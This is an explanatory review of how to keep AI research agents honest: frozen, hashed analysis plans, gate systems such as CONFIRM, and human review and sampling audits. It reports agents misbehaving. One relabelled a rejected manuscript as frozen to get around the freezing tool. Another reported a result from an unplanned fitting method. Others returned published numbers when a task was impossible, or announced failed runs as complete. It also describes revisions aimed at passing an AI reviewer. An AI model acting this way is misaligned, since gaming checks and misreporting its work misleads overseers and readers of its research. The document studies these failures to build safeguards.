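Replaying agents would be impractical here, because 240 replays would take 720,000 processor hours if each used the full allowance. As a check that takes much less compute, researchers can fix the final method, train it several times with new random seeds, and report the average of all those runs.

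## Fixing the analysis plan before the results are seen

Fixing the method before the final runs also works for studies that report p-values. *Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis, the data and the tests, usually on a public registry, before anyone sees the results. If the agent follows such a plan, it can't pick the most favourable of several results, so the p-value needs no replay correction.

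### What preregistration did in medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large US trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Thirty came out before 2000. None of those had registered its outcomes in advance, and 17 of them (57%) reported a benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials had registered, and two (8%) reported a benefit.

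Registration may not explain the whole drop, since other things changed over those decades. For example, drug developers may already have found the treatments with large effects. The registered trials provide more direct evidence of registration's effect. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, which the researchers could have presented as the main result if they had been free to choose it after seeing the results.

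Psychologists took up preregistration later, after finding that many published results did not replicate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a large 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This suggests less selective analysis, but it doesn't show that their positive findings replicate more often.

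### Why a timestamp is weak evidence

Registering a clinical trial before the first patient enrols is meaningful because the results don't exist yet. An agent that already has a hospital's blood pressure data could run 40 analyses in an afternoon, pick the best one, register a plan that calls for exactly that analysis, and then rerun it as if for the first time. The registration would still be dated before the reported analysis. The agent could also register several plans and mention only the one that worked.

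The recorded date of a plan can be unreliable. Many studies of AI agents keep their plans in Git, a version control system that lets users set the date of an entry by hand. *Layered Mutability* (2026) used a private repository and describes its preregistration as self-asserted until outsiders can check the record. The program that decided the study's verdict applied a looser rule than the one in the plan, and the researchers corrected the program 42 seconds after recording the verdict. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the researchers formally sealed one criterion after reading the results table, so they do not call that test preregistered.

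It is better to record the analysis plan publicly, because readers can then see any later changes. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) published each plan and amendment before the runs it governed. A public record still can't rule out an earlier private run.

A reviewer can also check afterwards whether the plans came before the experiments. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had an agent carry out five studies and commit its plans before the experiments, and a reviewer model from another developer checked this order. But Fujimura amended the overall project's preregistration after seeing three of the results, to count a pilot run as one of the five studies. Fujimura disclosed the amendment, so readers can judge how much it matters.

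### Making a plan binding

A binding plan restricts what the agent can see and do. It starts with a *schema*, a fixed list of fields that a program can check. In the blood pressure study, the fields might specify systolic pressure at six months, the patients to include, the variables to adjust for, the statistical test and the result that counts as a pass. A plan consisting only of "test whether the drug improves blood pressure" would fail the check.

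Once the agent has written the plan, the system computes its *cryptographic hash*. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the plan. If someone outside the agent's control holds the hash, the agent can't change the plan later without being detected. The hash doesn't show what the agent knew when it wrote the plan, so the agent must also have no access to the outcome data until the plan is hashed. Before then, it may see that the data file has a column for systolic blood pressure, but not the readings.

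Once the plan is frozen, separate code should read it and run the analysis, because an agent writing its own script could depart from the plan by accident or on purpose. A program should also log every test, since an agent may undercount them.

Some researchers already enforce parts of this in code. In two of the studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the program that loads the test data opened it only if the named preregistration was on record and unmodified. The researchers also published hashes of the trained models before scoring them, so they could not swap in a better one later.

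*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes AFS, a research platform that builds similar rules into the whole workflow. Each project has an *inquiry contract*, which states the research questions and the conditions for closing each one. A condition can be a numerical threshold or an observable statement, such as "three competing explanations have each been tested". The platform freezes the conditions before work begins and won't start an experiment without a frozen plan. The platform itself counts the conditions that have evidence, instead of relying on the agent's report.

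The developers added some of these rules after agents got around weaker ones. In one project, the tool for freezing documents rejected a manuscript that still needed revision. The agent saved the file again, labeled as frozen, and recorded the tool's rejection as its reason. The platform now rejects that label unless the freezing tool wrote it. In another project, a check required a numerical threshold for a historical question that had nothing to measure. The agent made one up, which the schema could not prevent because it could ensure that the field had an entry but not that the entry made sense.

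A simulation study on the same platform shows why the plan must fix the method as well as the threshold. The agent estimated the temperature at which the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, loses its magnetism. The exact value is 2.269185. The frozen plan required the estimate from a weighted fit to fall within two standard errors of this value. The agent's first draft reported success with 2.269287, which was 1.17 standard errors away but came from an unweighted fit. The weighted fit gave 2.268776, about 2.8 standard errors away, so the hypothesis failed.

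Four rounds of AI review missed the switch in fitting method, but a person caught it. The frozen plan made it possible to prove the error, but someone still had to compare the plan with the draft. If separate code had read the method directly from the plan, the wrong number would probably not have reached the draft.

A language model's training text may include papers about a public dataset, so the model may be able to guess the results before it opens the file. File permissions cannot prevent this. The risk matters most for well-studied data, where an agent can "predict" a finding that was in its training text.

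### CONFIRM's five gates

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete frozen-plan system so far, which is built for studies of brain scans. A language model turns a question into a plan, the system hashes and locks the plan before reading any outcome data, and ordinary programs run the analysis. Five gates then determine whether the agent may report the claim. The language model receives the results only to write a summary, and another program discards any number in the summary that doesn't match the record.

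One example is a plan to test whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with Alzheimer's dementia than in healthy people. The plan specifies two collections of scans, ADNI for the main test and OASIS-3 for the replication. It adjusts for age, sex, head size, scanning site and scanner, and predicts a smaller hippocampus in the patients.

| Gate | What the hippocampus claim must pass |
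|---|---|
| Search history and multiplicity | The difference is significant after correction for every test |
| Measured confounds | The analysis adjusts for site, scanner and any other recorded scanning variable that differs between the groups |
| Power | The study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations |
| Analytic stability | At least 60% of 24 alternative analyses give a consistent result |
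| Independent replication | The patients in OASIS-3 also have a smaller hippocampus, with p below 0.05 |

The multiplicity gate divides the significance threshold by the largest of three counts: the tests the plan declared, the tests in the agent's history and the measurements the code actually fitted. Suppose the plan declares one test, but the log shows that the agent ran 40. The threshold is then 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. A p-value of 0.004 would pass as a single test, but it fails here. The gate also rejects a claim if its search history is unknown. It can't count tests that the agent ran where no log was kept.

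The power gate depends on the size of the study, not its result. In a simple comparison of two groups at the 5% level, a study needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

The 24 default analyses for stability cover every combination of including or omitting head size, including or omitting site, three ways of handling outliers and two kinds of regression. This could penalize a sound claim, because if an effect appears only after adjusting for site, the 12 analyses that omit site will miss it and the claim can't reach 60%.

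Before seeing the results, users must choose which standard a claim has to meet. The strictest standard, Full, requires the claim to pass all five gates. Screen requires only the multiplicity and confound gates, and Replicate adds the replication gate to those two.

### Testing the gates

To test CONFIRM, Wei and colleagues built NeuroClaimBench, a set of 489 claims with frozen plans and data. It includes 150 *controls*, studies with a deliberate flaw. In 42 of them, the patients and healthy people came mostly from different scanning sites, and the analysis ignored this. Other claims were labeled by whether the published literature supports them. Language models proposed these labels, and experts reviewed them.

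The researchers compared CONFIRM with adapted decision rules from two other systems, VERITAS and NeuroClaw. They also tested a single language model as judge and a filter that accepted any result with p below 0.05 in every dataset. The table shows the share of claims each method accepted.

| Method | Flawed controls (150) | Literature-supported claims (31) | Literature-unsupported claims (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
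| CONFIRM, Full | 0% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Replicate | 1% | 48% | 13% |
| CONFIRM, Screen | 3% | 61% | 40% |
| NeuroClaw (three AI critics) | 23% | 48% | 13% |
| Significance filter | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| Single AI judge | 29% | 55% | 20% |
| VERITAS (fixed rules) | 38% | 65% | 40% |

CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of the flawed controls, compared with 23–38% for the other methods, and recovered up to 61% of the supported claims. It reached 61% under the Screen standard, which also accepted 40% of the unsupported claims. The Full standard accepted no flawed controls but recovered only 48% of the supported claims.

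The controls also favor CONFIRM because they break the rules that its gates enforce. The confound gate checks whether an analysis omits a site variable that differs between the groups, and the researchers made the 42 site controls by omitting such a variable. These 42 account for 74–98% of the flawed controls that the other methods accepted. CONFIRM's near-perfect score therefore shows that the gates work as designed, but not how often they would catch unanticipated flaws.

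On the claims from the literature, the five gates did no better than the significance filter. The gates accepted 15 supported and two unsupported claims, while the filter accepted 16 supported and two unsupported. The test included only 15 unsupported claims, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

The AI judges accepted most of the site-confounded claims even though they had received the evidence that site and diagnosis were linked. A simple program works better here than a language model because it applies the rule every time. Auditing NeuroClaw's decisions with Full cut the share of flawed controls accepted from 23% to zero, and every supported claim NeuroClaw had accepted stayed accepted.

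Removing one gate at a time shows which ones mattered in this test. Without the confound gate, Full accepted 24% of the controls. Without the replication gate, it accepted 26 percentage points more of the unsupported claims. Removing the multiplicity correction or the stability gate changed nothing, because other gates rejected the same claims. Support for correcting for multiple tests therefore has to come from other evidence, such as the experiments in which agents found significant effects in data that had none.

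Full also withheld 30 of 51 supported claims (59%) in a larger set that included whole-brain patterns. Of those 30, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset. Wei and colleagues conclude that these effects do not hold in their data under a plan fixed in advance. Some of the published findings may be wrong, but a true effect can also miss p < 0.05 in a second sample by chance, and the frozen plan may differ from the original study's.

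### When a language model is the measuring instrument

Researchers use language models to label texts or to stand in for human participants. Preregistration works differently in these studies because researchers can generate new data for pennies by changing the prompt.

Vaccaro tested whether language models show *anchoring*, the human tendency to give higher estimates after seeing a high number. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some versions showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could report any of these conclusions by choosing a version that supported it, and could make it look robust by finding three models that agreed. Each version used only one question,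 so some of the variation in results may be noise that a normal study would average out.

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for such studies. It fixes the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the settings and the rules for handling refusals. Researchers also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which partly addresses the problem of registering after a private search, though a dishonest researcher can still lie about this.

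A stronger approach is to commit to using a model that hasn't been released yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest that researchers develop their method on current models, register it along with a list of eligible model families, and then run it on the first eligible model to come out. Researchers can't tune their prompts to that model because they can't use it before it is released. Among the models in the study, the median wait for the next release was about ten days.

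Fixing the analysis plan in advance protects a study only if settings that give a favourable result on one model tend not to do so on the next. The researchers tested 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models read food diaries from two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which was no more likely to be the second day than the first. A configuration counted as a *hack* if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

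For the reviews, 17 of 23 hacks (73.9%) did not work on the next model, and for the diaries, 32 of 44 (72.7%) did not. The researchers also preregistered their own test, in which six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on the next one.

The diary result is weaker than it looks because the 53% threshold for a hack is so low. With 100 diary pairs, a fair coin would reach it about 31% of the time. Significance in a one-sided test would require 59%, and only two of the 184 usable results reached that. Most of these "hacks" could therefore be due to chance. Consistent with this, 27% of them carried over to the next model, close to the 24% of all results that counted as hacks. The review task gives better evidence that some settings transfer, since 26% of its hacks carried over, compared with a base rate of 12%.

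The protocol should still help, because the researcher gets only one attempt on the new model instead of unlimited attempts. In the diary task, it also detected real effects about as well as repeating the test on the same model did. The same idea would work in the blood pressure study if the agent froze its plan now and ran it on patients who join the database next year.

### Leaving room to explore

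Many good discoveries come from noticing something odd in the data, and a common objection to fixed plans is that an agent that can only run its original plan would miss them. Vaccaro replies that preregistration permits exploration as long as researchers label it, and that a surprising result becomes more credible if a second, preregistered study confirms it.

CONFIRM limits how the language model can explore after a claim fails. The system shows the model which gate the claim failed, and the model may propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. A program rejects any revision that changes the main question, the predicted direction, the datasets or the thresholds, or that removes a variable the first plan adjusted for. Every new hypothesis counts as another test in the multiple-testing correction. A revision that passes remains exploratory until the system runs it on *held-out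 data*, which the agent has never used.

In one case, CONFIRM withheld the claim that older healthy people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. It did so because researchers had processed the scans with four versions of the same software, and the version was related to the person's age. The language model proposed three revisions that adjusted for the version. The program rejected one because it also restricted the sample to people over 65. The other two passed on both the original and the held-out data.

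The model revised 215 failed claims and tested 2,971 plans, of which only 70 passed every gate. Of those tried on held-out data, 17% passed again, about twice the rate for revisions made without the diagnosis. Most still failed, so an agent should test a successful follow-up on new data before reporting it as confirmed.

POPPER, introduced in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), allows even more freedom. It tests a broad hypothesis through a series of narrower ones. One agent designs each test after seeing the results of earlier tests, but it sees only a description of the data, such as the column names. A second agent then runs the test.

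POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. It multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which keeps the chance of a false positive at or below 10% no matter when the agent stops. The agent can keep testing, but each unsuccessful test lowers the product and makes the hypothesis harder to accept. In an example about whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune signal, the figures fit the formula e = 0.5 / √p. The first test gave p = 1, so e was 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, so e was 5.3 and the product rose to about 2.7. After two more attempts, one of which produced no p-value, the product reached 30.8.

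On shuffled data with no real effects, POPPER accepted 8–10% of hypotheses when it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about the rate guaranteed in theory. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it accepted 23% on one dataset and 78% on another. The guarantee holds only if every p-value is valid and every narrow test follows from the main hypothesis, and the weaker model evidently failed to ensure this.

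### Whether frozen plans lead to findings that replicate

None of these studies shows that preregistration raises the later replication rate of agents' findings. The closest evidence comes from CONFIRM, where Wei and colleagues used held-out data to rerun the same plans for claims that had passed Full ("confirmed") or failed it ("withheld"). In the rerun, 41 of the 65 confirmed claims (63%) and 22 of the 144 withheld claims (15%) passed the replication gate. Only 16 of the confirmed claims (25%) passed all five gates again, although another 22 failed solely because the held-out sample was too small for the power gate.

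The gates are clearly good at picking out claims that will replicate. But a claim had to replicate once to pass Full, so it's not surprising that such claims did better the second time. All the claims compared had frozen plans, so the comparison doesn't show whether freezing the plan made any difference. Fujimura's five studies have no comparison group without preregistration, and *Research-Native by Construction* reports no benchmark.

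To test directly whether freezing the analysis plan helps, researchers could give many agents the same questions, make half of them freeze a plan before seeing the outcomes, and then check every main finding on new data. Freezing the plan could make a large difference when the prompt calls for a striking result, but it might change very little when the prompt is neutral and there is a standard analysis to follow.

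## What human review adds and where it fails

Freezing the plan keeps an agent from changing its question and tests, but someone still has to decide whether those are the right ones. If the plan for the blood pressure study only compares patients before and after the prescription, the agent can follow it exactly and still not learn whether the drug works. Someone who knows the field would probably object before the agent ran anything.

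### Where a person can act

| When a person acts | What an expert can catch | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question and standard | A question the data cannot answer, a pass mark that is too easy | Little, and only once even if many agents work on the question |
| Approving the plan | No comparison group, a poor outcome measure, zeros that stand for missing readings | A short document to read, plus a look at the data |
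| Stepping in during the run | A broken baseline, a substituted method, a dead end | Potentially the most, because someone has to follow the work |
| Auditing a sample of claims | Some individual errors, and roughly how common errors are | Grows with the size of the sample |
| Judging the finished paper | Overclaiming, implausible results, work that does not answer the question | Days for a thorough review |

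Early checks take little effort, but they can't catch mistakes the agent makes later. Stepping in during the run can, but it slows the agent down. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe building tools to direct the research and check each result before the work moved on. They found that this mostly made the agents stop and wait. When they left the agents alone, output rose so much that they couldn't keep up with reading it. Some systems, such as AutoResearchClaw, offer several levels of human involvement.

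### Teams with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) used a randomized experiment to measure what people add. They assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams of about three. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, and the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the 35 AI-led teams, ChatGPT had to do the work. Members uploaded the article, code and data without reading them, and could run only the code ChatGPT gave them.

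Each team received one of 12 published studies in economics, political science or psychology. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few results the organizers had chosen, find coding errors, and propose and run up to two new robustness checks. An error counted as major if it could affect the claim under test, for example by changing the outcome variable.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
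| Reproduced the results | 94% (31 of 33) | 91% (32 of 35) | 37% (13 of 35) |
| Average minutes to reproduce | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

AI-assisted teams did about as well as human-only teams on most measures but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in major errors was significant after adjusting for team and event (p = 0.006), but only barely significant in the raw averages (p = 0.049).

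The cause remains unclear. Over-reliance is an obvious explanation, since a team that trusts ChatGPT's account of the code may not read the code itself. If that were the cause, the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT more should have found fewer errors than those that used it less. They found slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

Human-only teams also missed most of the known errors in their studies; the adjusted differences between groups imply that they missed roughly 78%. The average team across all three groups missed 85%. A specialist with more time and no other tasks might do better.

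The 37% figure is out of date. The events took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. ChatGPT could run Python but had no built-in support for R or Stata, the languages the teams worked in.

Current agents are much better at rerunning code. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested two of them on 221 tasks from 54 papers in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). Claude Code, running Opus 4.6 with no human help, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right, and every task for 35.8% of the papers, partly because it often failed to fix missing software packages or file paths written for someone else's computer.

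The papers differ from those in the 2024 experiment, and apart from ten impossible tasks, the test included only results that the researchers had already reproduced three times. But Brodeur and colleagues had also reproduced their chosen results in advance, so the best agents are probably now close to human teams at this task. Judging whether a paper reproduces is harder because it also requires comparing the output with the paper's claims. The best agent in *REPRO-Bench* (2025) judged 36.6% of 112 papers correctly, though that agent is also old now.

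Neither test measured how well agents find coding errors, the task on which human-only teams most clearly outperformed AI-assisted ones. That lead has probably shrunk as AI reviewers have improved.

Someone also has to decide what the agent may see. The ten impossible tasks lacked necessary data or code, and the correct answer was to say so. Claude Code did this every time when it had only the study's files. When it also had the published paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% because it tended to return the published number instead. Whoever sets up the check can avoid this by withholding the paper.

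### Asking the authors what should run

When code fails, a reviewer often can't tell whether it is broken or its authors never expected it to finish in half an hour on a small machine. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had authors complete a checklist for each table and figure before the conference STAI-X 2026 published its 36 accepted papers. The authors listed the script to run, the expected output and running time, and anything others would not be able to reproduce.

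An agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of 133 tables and figures. A second agent decided whether to ask the authors to explain or repair something, and human reviewers had to approve each request.

The code produced output for only 48 of the 133 items. Of the 85 failures, 68 needed no action from the authors, often because the full experiment was too long for the audit or the authors had already disclosed the limitation. After human review, 20 issues from ten papers went to the authors. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. The agents had also called for action on 20 items, so the approval step does not seem to have filtered out any requests.

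Human judgment made more difference in closing the issues. After the authors responded, the agent recommended closing 15 and keeping five open. Reviewers closed two of those five without asking the authors for anything more. In one case, the agent had reported a calculation as missing when it was elsewhere in the code. The other three were closed after the authors explained further.

For six of the closed issues, the agent had confirmed only that the missing code was now there, not that the result reproduced. Dong and colleagues also did not measure how many problems the audit missed.

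To find out what the checklists contributed, they re-audited the ten papers with issues, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent asked for author action in 68 of 117 assessments with the completed checklists and 84 of 117 with the blank ones. Without a list of the real errors, we cannot tell how many of the 16 extra requests were justified.

The checklist for one paper said to assemble a table from saved results, and all three audits that had the checklist did this and looked no further. An audit with a blank checklist traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An author's honest instructions can therefore steer a check away from an error. The results also varied somewhat between audits. In three audits with the same completed checklists, the agent asked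 for action on 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 items.

### Judges who had worked on the same question

A paper can pass an audit like this and still not answer its question. Kirgis and colleagues call their test of agents on two unpublished research questions, described earlier, a *shadow evaluation*. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a prediction model was built for. The judges were authors on the original papers and had spent months on these questions, so they could spot weak reasoning that a reviewer with a few hours might miss.

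Both judges rejected the agents' papers, mainly because the experiments did not support the conclusions. The papers would have done well on many of the other safeguards, since the agents supplied code to reproduce every result and a review of their logs found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

The agent working on changed data tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who judged that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who judged the other paper, thought its main personality traits looked hand-picked and that its results came from choices made after the fact.

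The experts helped partly by separating fatal problems from minor ones. The AI reviews had also listed the fatal problems, but among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Neither paper was good, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

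Human review earlier in the run might have been more useful than the final verdict. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let a subagent waive this rule if it considered the exploration sufficient. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. If a person had needed to approve the method, they could have sent the agent back with most of its budget left, though the experiment did not test this.

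The judges also co-authored the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They disclose this and have released the reviews.

### What reviewers miss

Few papers get a reviewer who has spent months on the same question. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript. Training the reviewers helped little.

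Reviewers also disagree with each other. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true. For example, if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and only 12 or 13 of those are the same, they disagree on about 25. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an agent's paper is good.

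Fluent, confident writing may make an agent's errors even harder to notice. Most of the persona-driven reports in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* passed review by a majority of human experts. Progress messages can also mislead supervisors who read nothing else. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a test of 97 scientific workflows in which three-quarters of one agent program's failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete.

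### More papers than people can read

ScientistTwo, a research agent from Google, takes a problem from a published machine learning paper and tries to beat the published method. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that it succeeded on 86 of 107 problems and wrote a paper about each. On the problems whose costs they analyzed, a paper took two to three days and cost about $3,765.

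Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that people read only 33 of the agent's 86 papers. Nine experienced reviewers compared these with accepted human papers on a five-point scale, where 3 means equal. They rated the agent's papers 3.0 overall, 2.9 for method and 3.5 for the choice of baselines and benchmarks. The 33 were the papers based on NeurIPS problems, not a random sample, so people scored none of the 53 based on problems from two other conferences.

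The evidence for the rest comes from AI reviewers. ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of all 86 papers, but ScientistTwo had used ScholarPeer's reviews to revise them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in the revisions, accepted 72.1%. It was the most lenient of the review tools that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents.

A second round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate on one set of 49 papers from 79.6% to 93.9%, while the Stanford tool's rate fell from 73.5% to 69.4%. The fall is only two papers, but the second round apparently did more to get papers past ScholarPeer than to improve them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes another research agent, also concludes that review scores are not enough and that authors need to inspect the work themselves.

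ScientistTwo used Claude Opus 4.8 for coding, the same model that wrote the two papers Africa and Nguyen rejected. ScientistTwo's better reviews may reflect a better system around the model, but they may also reflect less demanding judges or easier problems, since each problem came with datasets and a score to beat. Nam and colleagues also evaluated their own system.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also have a review backlog. In a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, their agents produced enough material for 45 potential papers and eight proposed programs of experiments. If each of the 53 took three working days to review, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. The three-day figure is an assumption and is probably too low for a careful check. Reproducing a study's results, which is a narrower job than reviewing it, costs about $365 on average across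 ten leading economics journals, according to a figure that Brodeur and colleagues cite.

Requiring a human signature on every result would not ensure that anyone had reviewed it. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that if careers depended on how much people reviewed, the easy course would be to approve work without reading it, and nobody could tell from the signature. They also report that agents found every known error in their material before any person had looked at it. This doesn't show that agents are better reviewers than people, because no one independently checked the same material.

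### Checking a random sample

Experts could instead check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change.

Suppose agents have accepted 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. An expert who checks 20 claims at random has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one error. But the sample contains only two errors on average, and correcting those would leave 98 in the other 980 claims.

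The 88% figure also holds only if the expert recognizes every error. If the expert catches only 30% of them, roughly the rate in the trials of peer reviewers, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

Finding no errors in a small sample of claims doesn't show that the error rate is low. If 14% of all claims were wrong, a random sample of 20 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an expert would have to check about 300 random claims and find no errors.

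Checking a sample can lead to many more corrections when errors share a cause. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a program that calculates bounds for optimization problems, along with certificates that a separate program checks. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. An agent later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. After the agents fixed it and rechecked every record, only 188 of the bounds still passed, although none of the others was shown to be false.

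About 30% of the original certificates were therefore invalid. A random sample of five would have had about an 83% chance of including an invalid one, and an expert who traced it to the checking program could have exposed the rest. Finding one miscopied number in a paper would not expose other errors in the same way.

### Sending the riskiest claims to people

Experts can find more errors if they start with the claims most likely to be wrong or most harmful if they are. In the blood pressure study, the 6 mmHg result and the handling of missing readings matter more than a patient count in an appendix. On some software teams, people already review only the changes they consider risky and leave the rest to tests and AI review.

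Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong and experts have time to check 200. A random 200 would contain about 20 of the errors. If a risk score ranked 60 of the errors in its top 200, the experts could find three times as many, but the 800 unchecked claims would still contain 40.

AI reviewers are poorly calibrated, but their stated confidence could still help rank claims for people to check. For example, a reviewer might report 99% confidence in claims that are right 90% of the time, and 95% in claims that are right 70% of the time. People who started with the lowest-confidence claims would still check the riskier ones first, but they could not tell from these numbers when it was safe to stop.

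The ranking may also be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues tested current models on standard benchmarks and report that the models were still poor at telling their successes from their failures.

Other signals do not depend on a model's confidence, such as a number that a tracing program cannot match, a disagreement between two reviewers, or a change to the plan. The STAI-X audit shows how one simple signal, code that fails to produce output, would have performed. Authors needed to act on 17 of the 85 items whose code failed (20%), compared with three of the 48 whose code succeeded (6%). Sending only the failures to people would have covered 17 of the 20 known problems but still required them to check 85 of the 133 items.

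Experts' intuition about where agents fail is also unreliable. Before running their experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. The agents resolved all but one of the technical errors they encountered, but failed because of poor research judgment.

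Experts should therefore spend some of their time checking a random sample of the claims that the score rates as safe. If these are wrong about as often as the claims rated riskiest, the score is not separating risky claims from safe ones.

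## What happens when safeguards are combined

Many research agents use several safeguards at once, so a good result does not show which of them helped. Some researchers have used ablations to find out.

### How AutoResearchClaw works

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent of the same name that takes an idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. Early on, three agents debate possible hypotheses. One proposes risky ideas, another checks whether they are feasible, and the third looks for weaknesses. A fourth agent turns the debate into two to four testable hypotheses. Another panel debates the results before the writing begins. In the main tests every agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.3-codex, so these were debates between roles, not cross-model review.

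If an experiment crashes or produces meaningless output, a repair loop diagnoses the fault, fixes the code and runs it again. The system can also change the experiment or go back to the hypotheses. It records lessons from past failures and adds them to the prompts of later runs.

While the experiments run, the system builds a registry of every value they produce, sorted by experimental condition. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it. A program then checks each number in the draft against the registry. If it can't match a number in the abstract, experiments or results section, it rejects the whole document. It replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder. The system also looks up every reference in scholarly databases and removes those it judges to be invented.

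Liu and colleagues tested AutoResearchClaw on ARC-Bench, their own set of 25 small machine learning topics. One topic is which form of cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will do on new data, works best on small samples. Two AI reviewers graded each submission's code, execution and analysis, with analysis counting for half, and human experts graded a subset. AutoResearchClaw scored 0.596 out of 1 without human guidance and 0.648 with it. Two earlier agents, AIDE-ML and AI Scientist-v2, scored 0.511 and 0.419. The headline advantage of 54.7% over AI Scientist-v2 is based on the guided score, and without guidance the advantage is 42%.

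### Seven levels of human involvement

For ten of the topics, the system wrote full papers at seven levels of human involvement. The human involvement consisted of scripted guidance that Liu and colleagues inserted at set stages, and no people took part live. Each paper received a score from 1 to 10, and 5 or higher counted as acceptance.

| Mode | When guidance arrived | Usable papers (of 10) | Mean score | Accepted (of 10 topics) |
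|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | Six key stages | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypotheses, design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Results, draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

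Liu and colleagues calculate acceptance as a share of usable papers, which gives CoPilot an acceptance rate of 87.5%. Most of the unusable runs stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper without usable results.

They conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than constant supervision. That may be right, but Step-by-Step received the same guidance as CoPilot at the six key stages and mostly bare approvals at the others. It's hard to see why those approvals would lower the score by two points. Each mode ran only once per topic, so chance could explain part of the gap.

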